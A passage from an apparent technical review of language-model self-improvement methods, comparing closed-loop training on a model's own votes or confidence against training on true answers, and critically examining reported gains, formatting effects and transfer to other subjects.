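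Similarly, revision helps only when it corrects more solutions than it makes wrong. In 100 sampled cases, one round corrected 27 wrong solutions and made 12 right ones wrong. For the 1-billion-parameter model, corrections and new errors were about equally common, so revision did not help.

The 27-billion-parameter model's trouble verifying solutions depended heavily on the prompt. On 60 test puzzles, its verdicts were right 68% of the time with instructions written for Knights and Knaves, but 90% with one of the general-purpose prompts.

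Wang and colleagues, who separated the two kinds of error in majority votes, give a theoretical reason why more data might not close the gap. They derive an upper bound on the error of a model that learns from preferences based on such votes. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of training pairs grows, but another part, which measures how far the preferences are from the true ones, may not. If a model prefers a certain faulty argument in a tenth of its pairs, using a million pairs instead of a thousand won't change that proportion. The bound allows for a lasting gap but doesn't prove there will be one. The same reasoning applies to systematic errors in a model's verdicts.

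### What unchanged pass@32 means

Over three closed-loop rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on the puzzles rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while its pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. Qi and colleagues take this as a sign that training made the model more likely to give solutions it could already find.

This is plausible, but guessing inflates pass@32 here, as it does on multiple-choice questions. 32 random guesses almost always include the right answer with two people, 64% of the time with five, and 12% of the time with eight. Averaged over all seven sizes, random guessing would score about 60%. The untrained model's 78% therefore includes an unknown number of lucky guesses, and if training reduced that number, reasoning could have improved without raising pass@32. Pass@32 for the oracle-trained model would help show whether the lack of change is specific to closed loops, but the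 paper does not report it.

On MATH-500, pass@32 also stayed level at about 94%, but there it had little room to rise.

### Training on broader problems

The gains were smaller when Qi and colleagues trained on 20,000 samples from OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning problems that includes proofs and science questions.

| Test | Gemma 4B before | Gemma 4B after | Qwen 7B before | Qwen 7B after |
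|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.2% | 89.0% | 90.2% | 90.6% |
| MATH-500 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 73.5% | 76.0% |
| Hardest level of MATH | 53.7% | 55.1% | 49.7% | 51.5% |
| TabMWP (word problems with tables) | 84.5% | 87.4% | 91.9% | 92.3% |

Many of the training problems have no answer that a program can check, so there is no oracle run to compare these figures with, and a gap can't be measured. Doubling the self-generated pairs from 20,000 to 40,000 brought little further benefit and slightly lowered some scores.

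Qi and colleagues suspect that the models could not reliably judge open-ended solutions, but acknowledge that they cannot separate this from other causes. Their measurements cast doubt on it as a full explanation. On 60 MATH problems, the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts were right 81% to 89% of the time, depending on the prompt. On Knights and Knaves, where training helped far more, its accuracy was only 53% to 60%. OpenThoughts3 may be harder to judge than MATH, but these models also started with high scores and had less to gain.

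### From 10 digits to 75, and from 16 to 100

In arithmetic, a model's own answers have taken it much further beyond its original training problems. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, started with a small transformer of 14 million parameters and trained it on 2 million sums with correct answers. They then repeated three steps:

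1. Generate 50,000 sums with numbers one digit longer than before.
2. Have the model answer them, and treat its answers as correct.
3. Continue training on all the data so far, including the original correct answers, with half of each batch coming from the newest sums.

The abstract's reported extension from 10-digit to 100-digit addition combines two experiments. In one, the model learned addition of up to 16 digits with the digits reversed, then reached nearly perfect accuracy at 100 digits with no filtering of its answers. In the other, it learned ordinary addition of up to 10 digits and reached about 75 digits with a filter.

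Reversing the digits makes addition easier for a model that writes from left to right. To write the answer to 85513 + 68719 = 154232 in reverse, the model starts with 3 + 9 = 12, writes 2 and carries 1. Each new digit depends only on two digits and a carry. In the ordinary order, the model has to write the first digit of the answer before working out the carries it depends on.

Accuracy on ordinary addition collapsed after a few rounds if the model trained on all its own answers. Many wrong answers were too short because the model had left out digits. Lee and colleagues therefore discarded any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. With this filter, accuracy stayed above 98% up to 70 digits. The filter uses no correct answers, but it does rely on human knowledge that sums of equally long numbers have nearly equal lengths.

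Multiplication needed a stronger filter, so Lee and colleagues trained five models with different random seeds and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed. On five-digit by six-digit problems, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the filter were right. The models' mistakes differed enough that agreement was evidence of a correct answer. With this filter and the length filter combined, models that started with products of five-digit numbers reached nearly perfect accuracy on products of nine-digit numbers after 31 rounds of training.

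They also compared voting with an outside check on mazes, where the model had to find the shortest path. Keeping only the paths that three models agreed on worked about as well as keeping only those that a program confirmed had legal moves and ended in the right place. With voting, a model first trained on labelled paths of up to nine steps could eventually solve mazes that required 30.

### What made the long climb possible

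The model in these experiments relied on more than its own feedback. It started with millions of correct answers and kept training on them, a program supplied questions of exactly the right difficulty, and the voting filter used several models. But the model was never given correct answers to the longer sums. The results are strong evidence that a model can learn from its own labels to solve problems well beyond those for which it had correct answers, at least when the same short procedure works at every length.

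The small steps kept nearly all the new labels accurate, because a model that can add 16-digit numbers can usually add 17-digit ones. Qi and colleagues' model, by contrast, solved only 62% of the smallest puzzles at the start and could barely tell right solutions from wrong ones.

If too many labels are wrong, the errors build up from round to round, which Lee and colleagues call an *error avalanche*. When they added errors on purpose, those that resembled the model's real mistakes (missing digits and digits that were off by one) did more harm than random numbers of the right length. The model tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after five. Its accuracy on sums it had once labelled wrongly fell further in later rounds, but it could still improve on longer sums as long as wrongly labelled sums were rare.

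Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, offer a mathematical account of why moving gradually from easy to hard can work. In each round of their model, an outside checker keeps only the right answers, and the model trains on those. If x is the current success rate, the success rate after the next round is, leaving out a small correction, at least

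a − k/√x

where a is slightly below 1 and k becomes smaller as the number of questions grows. Better models produce more right answers, which gives them more to learn from. With a = 0.95 and k = 0.2, a model that starts at 30% is guaranteed to reach 58%, then 69%, then 71%, where the guarantee levels off. If it starts at 4%, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing. Practice on easier problems can lift a model out of that range before it attempts harder ones, provided the steps in difficulty are moderate.

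The theory assumes that every accepted answer is right, which a closed loop cannot ensure. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, filtering answers and raising difficulty in small steps kept errors low enough for the method to work. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) applies a similar recipe to large language models. It starts with labelled problems, then has the model label others and adds them in order of difficulty. But judging difficulty is uncertain outside arithmetic, which Lee and colleagues name as a limitation.

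### An earlier warning

Average scores can hide a failure to improve on hard problems. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, trained Mistral-7B repeatedly on its own answers to GSM8K's grade-school problems, then tested it on algebra from MATH, which has five levels of difficulty. Two training methods lowered overall accuracy on the algebra test. A third, which used preferences between right and wrong answers, raised it. With all three, the relative difference between the easiest and hardest levels grew:

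disparity = (accuracy at level 1 − accuracy at level 5) / accuracy at level 1

Wu and colleagues conclude that the third method improved on simple problems at the expense of complex ones. The disparity measure alone does not establish this, because it can rise even when accuracy improves on both. For example, if accuracy rose from 40% to 50% at level 1 and from 10% to 12% at level 5, the disparity would rise from 0.75 to 0.76.

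They also found that the model's responses became less varied. Given 64 attempts at each, the version from the first round could already solve nearly all the problems the model later learned to solve.

The study did not test a closed loop, though it is often relevant to discussions of them. Training began with the datasets' own solutions, and later rounds used the answer key to separate right responses from wrong ones. The narrowing it describes can therefore occur even when training uses correct answers, so it is not evidence that training on a model's own signals generalizes worse.

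Other research also finds that gains at one level of difficulty often carry over only partly to another. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked the problems in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had done on them. Neither easy nor hard training data consistently improved performance across all difficulty levels. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. When the training problems were all easy, every method tested except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on harder problems, though accuracy still fell as complexity rose.

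The results on Knights and Knaves puzzles are the opposite of the pattern Wu and colleagues warned about. Their disparity measure, applied to puzzles with 2–3 and 6–8 people, fell from 0.83 to 0.73 for the 4-billion-parameter model after two stages of training on its own verdicts, and to 0.67 after two stages on true answers. A likely reason is that larger puzzles follow the same rules as small ones, whereas hard algebra requires methods that grade-school word problems never use.

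## Whether gains carry to other subjects

Training on mathematics without outside information may raise a model's scores in history or programming, even though it cannot teach the model the date of a treaty or a programming language it has never seen. The model may carry out long chains of steps more reliably, or it may have learned to reason before it answers. It may also have learned only to finish its answers in the form that tests require, which can raise scores in many subjects at once.

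### The claims

Intuitor, which rewards a model for its own confidence, is the main example of a closed loop whose gains seem to reach another subject. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, on 7,500 competition problems from MATH and then tested it on programming. On LiveCodeBench, where a model writes programs that must pass a set of tests, its score rose from 9.3% to 15.3%. The same model scored 8.5% when it was trained with a reward for matching the true answers instead. On CRUXEval-O, which asks what a short Python function will return, the score rose from 23.6% to 41.6% with the confidence reward and to 34.1% with the true-answer reward. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence carries over better because it rewards the whole response and not just the final answer.

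Absolute Zero tests transfer in the other direction, from programming to mathematics. Zhao and colleagues report that training on self-written Python tasks raised the average mathematics score of a 7-billion-parameter base model by 10.9 points. A version of the model already specialized in code started 3.6 points lower in mathematics but gained 15.2 points, finishing 0.7 points higher. Expert code models trained on programming problems with verified rewards gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. This difference is large but hard to interpret, because those models differed from Absolute Zero in much more than who wrote the problems.

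Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a similar claim about a 3-billion-parameter code model in *The Path of Self-Evolving Large Language Models*. After the model was trained to predict what programs return, its mathematics scores rose by 53.8% on average. This gain is relative, so it looks large when the starting score is low. For example, a rise from 10% to 18% is a relative gain of 80%.

Models can also train on games. SPIRAL uses self-play on simple two-player games such as Kuhn poker, which has only three cards. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites SPIRAL as evidence that such play can strengthen a model's reasoning.

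Most of these methods rely on outside checks. Python checks the answers in both programming methods, and the rules of poker determine who wins. Zhang and colleagues' model also gets help from a stronger solver on a few tasks. Only Intuitor and R-Zero work without outside checks. R-Zero trains on mathematics questions it writes itself and marks the answers by vote.

### General knowledge after self-play

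R-Zero's largest reported gain outside mathematics is on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on subjects from law to engineering. Wang and colleagues, who developed the learnable information gain, ran R-Zero and Absolute Zero on the same two base models, five times each. They also tested the trained models on SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate disciplines, and on BBEH, a set of deliberately hard reasoning tasks.

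| Qwen3 base model | Training | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | BBEH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | None | 37.2% | 20.8% | 7.3% |
| | R-Zero | 51.4% | 27.6% | 10.4% |
| | Absolute Zero | 52.7% | 27.3% | 8.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | None | 51.6% | 28.2% | 8.5% |
| | R-Zero | 58.2% | 31.4% | 10.8% |
| | Absolute Zero | 60.5% | 32.1% | 11.0% |

R-Zero raised the smaller model's score by 14 points on MMLU-Pro but only 3 on BBEH. Both gains are about 40% of the starting score, but R-Zero removed 23% of the model's errors on MMLU-Pro and only 3% on BBEH. Training on mathematics therefore helped much less with hard reasoning tasks than the 40% gains suggest.

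Since R-Zero is a closed loop, its gain on MMLU-Pro cannot come from learning new facts. Part of the gain may come from questions that need calculation, because the test includes mathematics, physics and engineering, and part may come from better use of facts the model had already learned. Scores for each subject would help separate the two.

Another possibility is that the untrained 4-billion-parameter model's score understated its knowledge. R-Zero and Absolute Zero train on different subjects with different kinds of feedback, yet their gains on MMLU-Pro were almost the same. Both gains were also roughly half as large for the 8-billion-parameter model, which started 14 points higher. We would expect these results if much of the improvement came from learning to answer test questions properly, but they do not prove that it did.

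Wang and colleagues did not include oracle training by reinforcement learning, so their results cannot show whether R-Zero performs worse than it. The closest substitute is STaR, which fine-tunes a model on solutions that reach the known answer. STaR raised the smaller model's MMLU-Pro score only to 39.5%, but it trains too differently from R-Zero for a fair comparison.

### Learning to finish an answer

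In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much of an apparent gain came from formatting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH with self-certainty as the reward, and sorted its MATH-500 answers by correctness and whether they used the required format.

| Training step | Right and well formatted | Right but badly formatted | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
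| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The official score rose from 52.4% to 58.3% in the first 20 steps, although the number of right answers fell by two. (The paper gives the last total as 235, apparently by swapping it with the number of wrong answers.)

A model can also lose marks by running out of tokens. When asked for the product of eight sines, Qwen3-1.7B found the right answer, 9/256, after about 2,900 tokens, but it kept checking its work and reached the 3,072-token limit without giving a final answer. After 40 steps of training to reduce its token entropy, it wrote a short solution and stopped.

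The Intuitor results show signs of the same problem. The untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 2.6% on LiveCodeBench and 55.3% on GSM8K, well below the 3-billion-parameter model's 9.3% and 67.3%. The larger model probably scored lower because it often solved the problem and then went on to an unrelated one, not because it was worse at programming and arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues saw this behavior before training began.

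Before training, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 79.4% on MATH-500 but only 48.0% on GSM8K's grade-school problems. Intuitor raised the GSM8K score to 86.4%. Since the model could already solve competition problems, most of that gain probably came from how it presented its answers. Its score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench barely changed, from 35.8% to 35.6%.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) reported that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the reward is random. A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so the training must be strengthening something the model already tends to do. Therefore, if a Qwen model improves when its own confidence is the reward, that does not show that the model was more confident in the better answers.

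Zhao and colleagues ran this control for Intuitor by giving each of Qwen2.5-3B's responses a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model's performance on mathematics deteriorated severely, so confidence did contribute something in their set-up. The control would also need scores on the programming tests to show whether confidence contributed to transfer.

### When confidence helps and when it hurts

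*No Free Lunch* compared a base model with an instruction-tuned version of the same size. The table shows accuracy with self-certainty as the reward.

| Training step | Base, MATH-500 | Base, GSM8K | Instruction-tuned, MATH-500 | Instruction-tuned, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4% | 64.9% | 63.6% | 86.0% |
| 20 | 58.3% | 77.8% | 62.1% | 82.1% |
| 40 | 52.6% | 75.6% | 59.1% | 80.2% |
| 80 | 45.4% | 67.0% | 49.6% | 74.5% |

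The base model improved and then declined, while the instruction-tuned model declined from the start. Even at its best, the base model scored below the untrained instruction-tuned one. A study that reported only the base model's first 20 steps would show a large gain, even though the method had not yet matched ordinary instruction tuning.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to entropy. Base models usually begin less certain, so they have more to gain from becoming decisive. To test this, they blended the weights of the two versions:

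blend = r · instruction-tuned weights + (1 − r) · base weights

Blends with r up to 0.15 improved with training, but a blend with r = 0.2 improved little or not at all. This fits their explanation, but moving toward the instruction-tuned model probably also improves formatting, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether entropy or formatting made the difference.

The paper attributes the later decline to overconfidence. By step 80, Qwen3-1.7B used words such as "but", "wait" and "check" about a third less often than before training. In one late response, it correctly reduced a polynomial to 5x + 7x − 12x − 8x − 5x plus a constant, but summed the x terms to −5x instead of −13x and stopped without checking.

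The line between models that gain and models that lose is less clear than it appears in the comparison. The paper calls Qwen3-4B a base model, but it solved 50% of the AIME 2025 problems before training, whereas Wang and colleagues give 6.4% for Qwen3-4B-Base. Qwen3-4B had probably already been trained extensively to reason. With token entropy as the reward, its MATH-500 score rose from 59.1% to 78.8% over 80 steps, while its AIME score fell from 50.0% to 30.8%. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens on MATH-500 and 20,480 on AIME. Learning to write shorter responses would help on MATH-500 and could hurt on AIME, although AIME scores are noisy.

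Instruction-tuned models do not always get worse. In the Intuitor experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 43.6% to 47.6% on MATH-500. Results for base models also conflict. In the Intuitor experiments, Qwen2.5-3B reached 61.2% on MATH-500 after one pass through the MATH problems, or about 58 steps. In *No Free Lunch*, the same model with the same reward, questions and drift penalty had fallen to 49.6% by step 60. The reason for this disagreement is unclear, but it shows that a transfer score measured at one point in one run may not hold in another.

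### Gains on one test and losses on others

Training can also lower a model's scores on problems unlike those it trained on. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging*, had models solve training problems, then fine-tuned the models on the solutions that reached the known answer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, on the training dataset (GSM8K) and on two other sets of mathematics problems.

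| Model | GSM8K | SAT mathematics | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +9.3 | −18.8 | −11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | +5.3 | −15.6 | −9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | −4.5 | −25.0 | −4.1 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models memorized the training data instead of learning to reason. The table does not fully support this, because Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got worse on GSM8K too. The SAT losses are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests the test had only 32 questions. The MAWPS results are more informative, because MAWPS consists of simple arithmetic word problems, and better reasoning should not lower a model's score on those.

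Their proposed cause lies in which layers of the network change. To estimate how important layer n is for a task, they add up, over all its weights W,

Iₙ = Σ |∂L/∂W · W|

where L is the model's error on the task. Each term approximates how much the error would change without that weight. In a model specialized in mathematics, the early and late layers were the most important for MATH problems. Fine-tuning on self-written solutions changed the middle layers most, whereas full training on 700 billion tokens of real data had mainly changed the early and late ones.

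The evidence for this mismatch is weak. All layers changed by similar amounts during self-improvement, roughly 3.2 to 3.8 on the paper's scale, a difference of less than a fifth. As a remedy, Yuan and colleagues randomly drop part of the weight changes and then average the result with the original model. In a separate comparison, this kept a 20-point gain on GSM8K for Llama 2 without lowering its scores on the other four tests. Without the averaging, the model lost 21 to 25 points on three of them. The averaging applies to every layer, so its success suggests that the model had simply changed too much.

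This study used the answer key to filter solutions, so it doesn't test whether the model's own signals fall short. It also used supervised fine-tuning. In their paper on social games, He and colleagues cite findings that reinforcement learning generalizes better across domains and makes models forget less.

### How far true answers carry

Training on true answers is again the baseline for these gains and losses. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how far the gains from such training carry over to other subjects. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts at a time, changing only the prompts and the reward. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short Python problems, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

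| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 44.1% | 43.4% |
| Mathematics, true answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 61.1% | 43.4% |
| Questions from many fields, true answers | 77.6% | 84.2% | 62.2% | 38.9% |
| Everyday chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 56.4% | 49.0% |

Training on mathematics with true answers raised HumanEval scores by 24 points, three times the gain on MATH-500. But almost any training had a similar effect on HumanEval. Training on chat prompts, with responses scored by a separate human-preference model without access to reference answers, raised HumanEval scores by nearly as much. Little of the improvement in programming therefore came from anything specific to mathematics.

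Yin and colleagues argue that the gains come from better reasoning as well as tidier answers. On MATH-500, mathematics training reduced the share of correct but badly formatted answers from 1.8% to 0.6% and the share of reasoning errors from 26.6% to 19.6%, so formatting explains only about a seventh of that gain. In the *No Free Lunch* counts, formatting explained the whole gain, so the size of formatting's effect depends on the model and prompt. The analysis does not cover HumanEval, where the gain was much larger and formatting may have mattered more.

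GPQA scores did not improve with mathematics training. This is plausible for a test that depends heavily on scientific facts, though with 198 questions each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The study started from the same model as Wang and colleagues' R-Zero experiments, but the two share no tests outside mathematics, so its results cannot serve as the missing comparison for R-Zero.

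Gains from training with true answers can also fail to carry over to much more similar tasks. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to work backwards from the output of a function to its possible inputs. Suppose a function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5. The output 204 could then come from 204, 709 or six other inputs. A model can work out the options for each digit, or it can guess whole inputs and test them one by one.

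After training, the model solved about 90% of problems with unfamiliar functions of the same kind, mostly by working out the options. When the outputs differed in length from the inputs, it often guessed instead, and its accuracy dropped to 6%. Adding training problems with only one possible input made the model work out the options much more often on the harder tests and raised its accuracy on them. So even with a perfect reward, whether a method carries over can depend on the choice of training problems.

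Transfer can also vary between runs of the same experiment. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on three hidden-role games, in which players try to work out who is secretly on the other team. The model first imitated winning moves by stronger models and then learned from wins and losses. The table shows its win rates against a larger model.

| Training | Three trained games | Three new games |
|---|---|---|
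| None | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| Imitation, then 180 steps of game outcomes | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| The same, second run | 81.4% | 38.1% |

Both runs did equally well on the games they trained on, but the second lost its advantage on new games after reaching 51.4% at step 60. Ten shorter versions of the training averaged 45.8% on new games, so some transfer is probably real, but its size is hard to judge from a single run.

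Theory offers little help in predicting transfer. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) prove a minimum for a model's expected accuracy on new questions from the field it trained in. The minimum is the model's accuracy on the training questions minus an allowance, which shrinks when there are more questions and when the change to the weights compresses into fewer bits. In four fields, this minimum came within 6 to 11% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. A guarantee for another subject, such as law after training in mathematics, requires labelled questions from that subject, and it then amounts to a test score with a margin for sampling error.

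### The same model with both rewards

Very few studies train one version of a model on its own signals and another on true answers, then test both in another subject. The Intuitor paper is the main one, and in it Zhao and colleagues trained six models on mathematics in both ways. The table gives the change in each score, in points.

| Starting model | LiveCodeBench: confidence / true answers | CRUXEval-O: confidence / true answers | MMLU-Pro: confidence / true answers |
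|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +9.9 / +5.6 | +29.6 / +32.8 | +1.3 / +1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.0 / −0.8 | +18.0 / +10.5 | +0.2 / +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +16.4 / +17.4 | +39.6 / +36.0 | +1.7 / +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +8.0 / +7.6 | +6.9 / +2.9 | +1.8 / +1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +2.8 / +2.1 | +2.8 / +0.1 | +1.8 / +2.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | +0.5 / +0.5 | −2.3 / −2.0 | −0.4 / +0.1 |
| Average | +7.3 / +5.4 | +15.8 / +13.4 | +1.1 / +1.6 |

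Training on the model's own confidence did at least as well as training on true answers on the programming tests. Its widely quoted lead on LiveCodeBench comes mostly from the two smallest models and disappears at 7 and 14 billion parameters, though a small lead on CRUXEval-O remains. On MMLU-Pro, training on confidence did slightly worse on average, but almost all of that difference comes from Qwen2.5-3B.

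The starting model matters much more than the reward. The four Qwen base models improved by up to 40 points on CRUXEval-O, while the two models that had already learned to follow instructions changed little or got worse with either reward. No model gained more than 2.6 points on MMLU-Pro, the only test in the table that used its own original prompt instead of the chat-style prompt that the base models handled badly. These results suggest that much of the apparent transfer to programming came from learning to respond properly to a chat prompt, whether the reward was based on true answers or the model's confidence.

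Results from training on programming instead of mathematics support this reading. Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B with Intuitor on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. It reached 15.3% on LiveCodeBench, the same score as after training on mathematics, and its CRUXEval-O score was almost the same. The programming run was shorter and used a lower learning rate, so the match could be a coincidence. But if mathematics training had taught something that carried over to programming, one would expect training on programming to teach more.

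Some of the gain may come from models learning to reason before they answer. After Intuitor training, models often reasoned in ordinary language before writing code or filling in the required answer format, even when the prompt did not ask them to. On ten LiveCodeBench questions that Zhao and colleagues examined, a model trained on programming problems first learned to produce valid code and only later began to reason before writing it. Prompting the untrained model to reason first would show how much of the gain requires training.

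The 3-billion-parameter model's lead also depends on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. At the setting in the table, Intuitor scored 15.3% on LiveCodeBench. With a penalty one-fiftieth as large it scored 9.0%, and with no penalty it scored 8.1%, below the untrained model. Its MATH-500 score stayed between 59.8% and 61.8% across all settings, so a researcher who tuned the penalty on mathematics would have seen little sign that transfer to programming was disappearing.

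Results from rewarding a model's confidence may not hold for other signals it generates itself. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-3B for agreeing with its most frequent answer, it scored 8.6% on LiveCodeBench, almost the same as when trained on true answers. It scored 29.9% on CRUXEval-O, compared with 34.1% for true answers and 41.6% for confidence, and 39.8% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 40.3% for true answers and 37.9% for confidence. Llama scored lower with voting than with true answers on LiveCodeBench (10.9% against 12.7%) but higher on CRUXEval-O (28.1% against 26.6%). Voting and true answers both reward only the final answer, which may be why their effects carried over similarly. These results show no sign that voting falls much further behind true answers in other subjects than in mathematics, but with only two models and such small differences, a modest shortfall could easily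 go unnoticed.

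## What outside information adds

Outside information can enter a closed loop through the choice of questions or the grading of answers, and small amounts have helped. After a final stage of training on correct answers, Qi and colleagues' closed-loop model matched one trained on them throughout. A data filter that only rejected faulty programs kept self-play from collapsing. Other sources that are easier to provide than a full answer key include a proof checker, questions or documents people have already written, and the rules of a game; a model can also learn to consult a book.

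### A vote that needs a proof

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the majority answer only if the proof checker Lean confirms it. The model gives eight responses to a question, and the most frequent answer becomes the candidate. Lean accepts only formal statements, so three other models, each with 32 billion parameters, prepare its input. One translates the question and candidate answer into Lean, another checks that the translation is faithful, and the third tries up to 16 times to write a proof. If an attempt succeeds, every response with that answer receives a reward of 1 and the others receive 0.

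If no attempt succeeds, the answer may still be right, because the translation or the search for a proof may have failed instead. Rewarding the popular answer anyway would amount to ordinary voting, and giving every response the same reward would teach the model nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore use a fallback called ResZero, which mostly compares the remaining responses with each other:

- for a response with the popular answer, the reward is −cα + cα²
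- for any other response i, the reward is α(zᵢ − z̄) + cα²

Here α is the share of all responses that give the popular answer. Among the responses that give a different answer, zᵢ is the share of the others that agree with response i. The average of these shares is z̄, and c is 0.01. The rewards in each group add up to zero.

In the restaurant bill example, four responses gave $96, three gave the correct $108 and one gave $90. If Lean cannot confirm $96, zᵢ is 2/3 for each $108 response and 0 for the $90 response, and z̄ is 1/2.

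| Answer | Responses | Advantage under plain voting | ResZero reward | Advantage under ResZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $96 | 4 | +1 | −0.0025 | −0.02 |
| $108 (right) | 3 | −1 | +0.0858 | +0.84 |
| $90 | 1 | −1 | −0.2475 | −2.42 |

The right answer benefits only because it came second. If $90 had been right, ResZero would have penalized it most heavily. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, when the most frequent answer was wrong, all eight responses were wrong roughly 80% of the time, so ResZero usually had no right answer to promote. It probably helps mainly by stopping the model from settling on a single answer too soon.

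The proof check supplies very little information. Training went through 7,500 MATH problems six times, with one check per problem each time, so the model received at most 45,000 yes-or-no verdicts, or less than 6 kilobytes. On the training problems, 15.5% of the answers that passed the check were still wrong, mainly because Lean can correctly prove a statement that doesn't match the original question.

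The next table compares plain voting, the checked vote and oracle training. It averages five mathematics tests and four others, which cover programming (LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval-O), following instructions (IFEval) and general knowledge (MMLU-Pro).

| Model | Mathematics: vote | Mathematics: checked vote | Mathematics: true answers | Other: vote | Other: checked vote | Other: true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
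| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 34.9% | 39.1% | 38.7% | 29.8% | 30.8% | 31.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.4% | 32.8% | 32.0% | 30.3% | 30.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1% | 46.9% | 48.4% | 39.3% | 40.1% | 38.3% |

The proof check added 1.4 to 4.2 points over plain voting in mathematics, the training subject, but at most 1 point on the other tests. In mathematics, this made up most or all of the difference between voting and using true answers.

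### Can a checked vote transfer better than an answer key?

Chen and colleagues emphasize the result for Qwen2.5-7B outside mathematics, where the checked vote averaged 40.14%, 1.88 points higher than training with true answers. They suggest that rewarding verifiable correctness teaches skills that carry over to other subjects. But that does not explain the advantage over training with true answers, which also rewards correctness and does so more accurately.

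Greater variety in the model's answers is a more plausible explanation for the transfer, but it does not seem to be necessary. ResZero discourages the model from always giving the same answer, and on mathematics the checked vote raised the average pass@k above that of oracle training (64.0% against 62.5%). But a control run that gave every response a reward of zero when Lean could not confirm the answer had a lower pass@k, 61.4%, and still averaged 40.2% outside mathematics.

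Chance may explain the result better. With this model, plain voting also beat true answers outside mathematics by a full point. The other two models did better with true answers than with the checked vote. About two-thirds of the 1.88 points came from MMLU-Pro.

Another control shows how much results can vary. It rewarded the most frequent answer whether or not Lean confirmed it, which by the paper's formulas is the same reward as plain voting. Yet this run averaged 34.2% over all nine tests, compared with 41.4% for plain voting, and solved none of the AIME problems. Outside mathematics, the two runs differed by 1.6 points, almost as much as the claimed 1.88-point advantage over true answers. Chen and colleagues treat the low score as evidence against rewarding unconfirmed answers, but both runs rewarded them equally. Unless the runs differed in some other way, the gap must be due to chance,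 and the 1.88-point lead in one model is weak evidence of better transfer.

### Questions without answers

Wang and colleagues, who measured how much new material each round of self-play provides, also tested replacing the model's own questions with outside ones. Once self-play had run out of new material, they took questions from public mathematics collections and discarded the solutions. The model still labeled its own answers by majority vote.

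They selected the questions with two scores. One measures how much a question differs from the previous round, as before. For the other, they fit one small language model to question-and-answer pairs that the loop had marked as correct and another to pairs it had marked as incorrect:

score = cost of the text under the "correct" model − cost under the "incorrect" model

A positive score means the text looks more like problems the model gets wrong. Only questions with positive scores on both measures were kept. The loop's own votes determine which answers count as correct, so a mistake the model makes consistently is still marked correct.

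For Qwen3-4B-Base, this phase raised the average on seven mathematics tests from 53.55% to 55.67%, a gain of 2.12 points. The overall average, which adds three general tests, rose from 47.39% to 49.60%. The average on the general tests therefore rose by about 2.4 points, slightly more than the mathematics average, even though all the added outside questions were mathematical.

Extra training time alone probably doesn't explain this, since accuracy fell when self-play continued past the same stopping point. Overlap with the tests remains a concern because Wang and colleagues removed questions that duplicated the loop's own but describe no comparison with the test questions.

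### Documents as raw material

People can supply documents instead of finished questions and have the model write problems from them. SPICE, a self-play method from 2025, has a model turn passages into reasoning questions. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to whole environments. The model reads a passage and writes a Python program with its own rules and scoring, such as a game of deducing a hidden word. It then learns to succeed in that environment over one or more turns.

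The model also writes a hint for each environment. Part of its reward for designing the environment is

average score with the hint − average score without it

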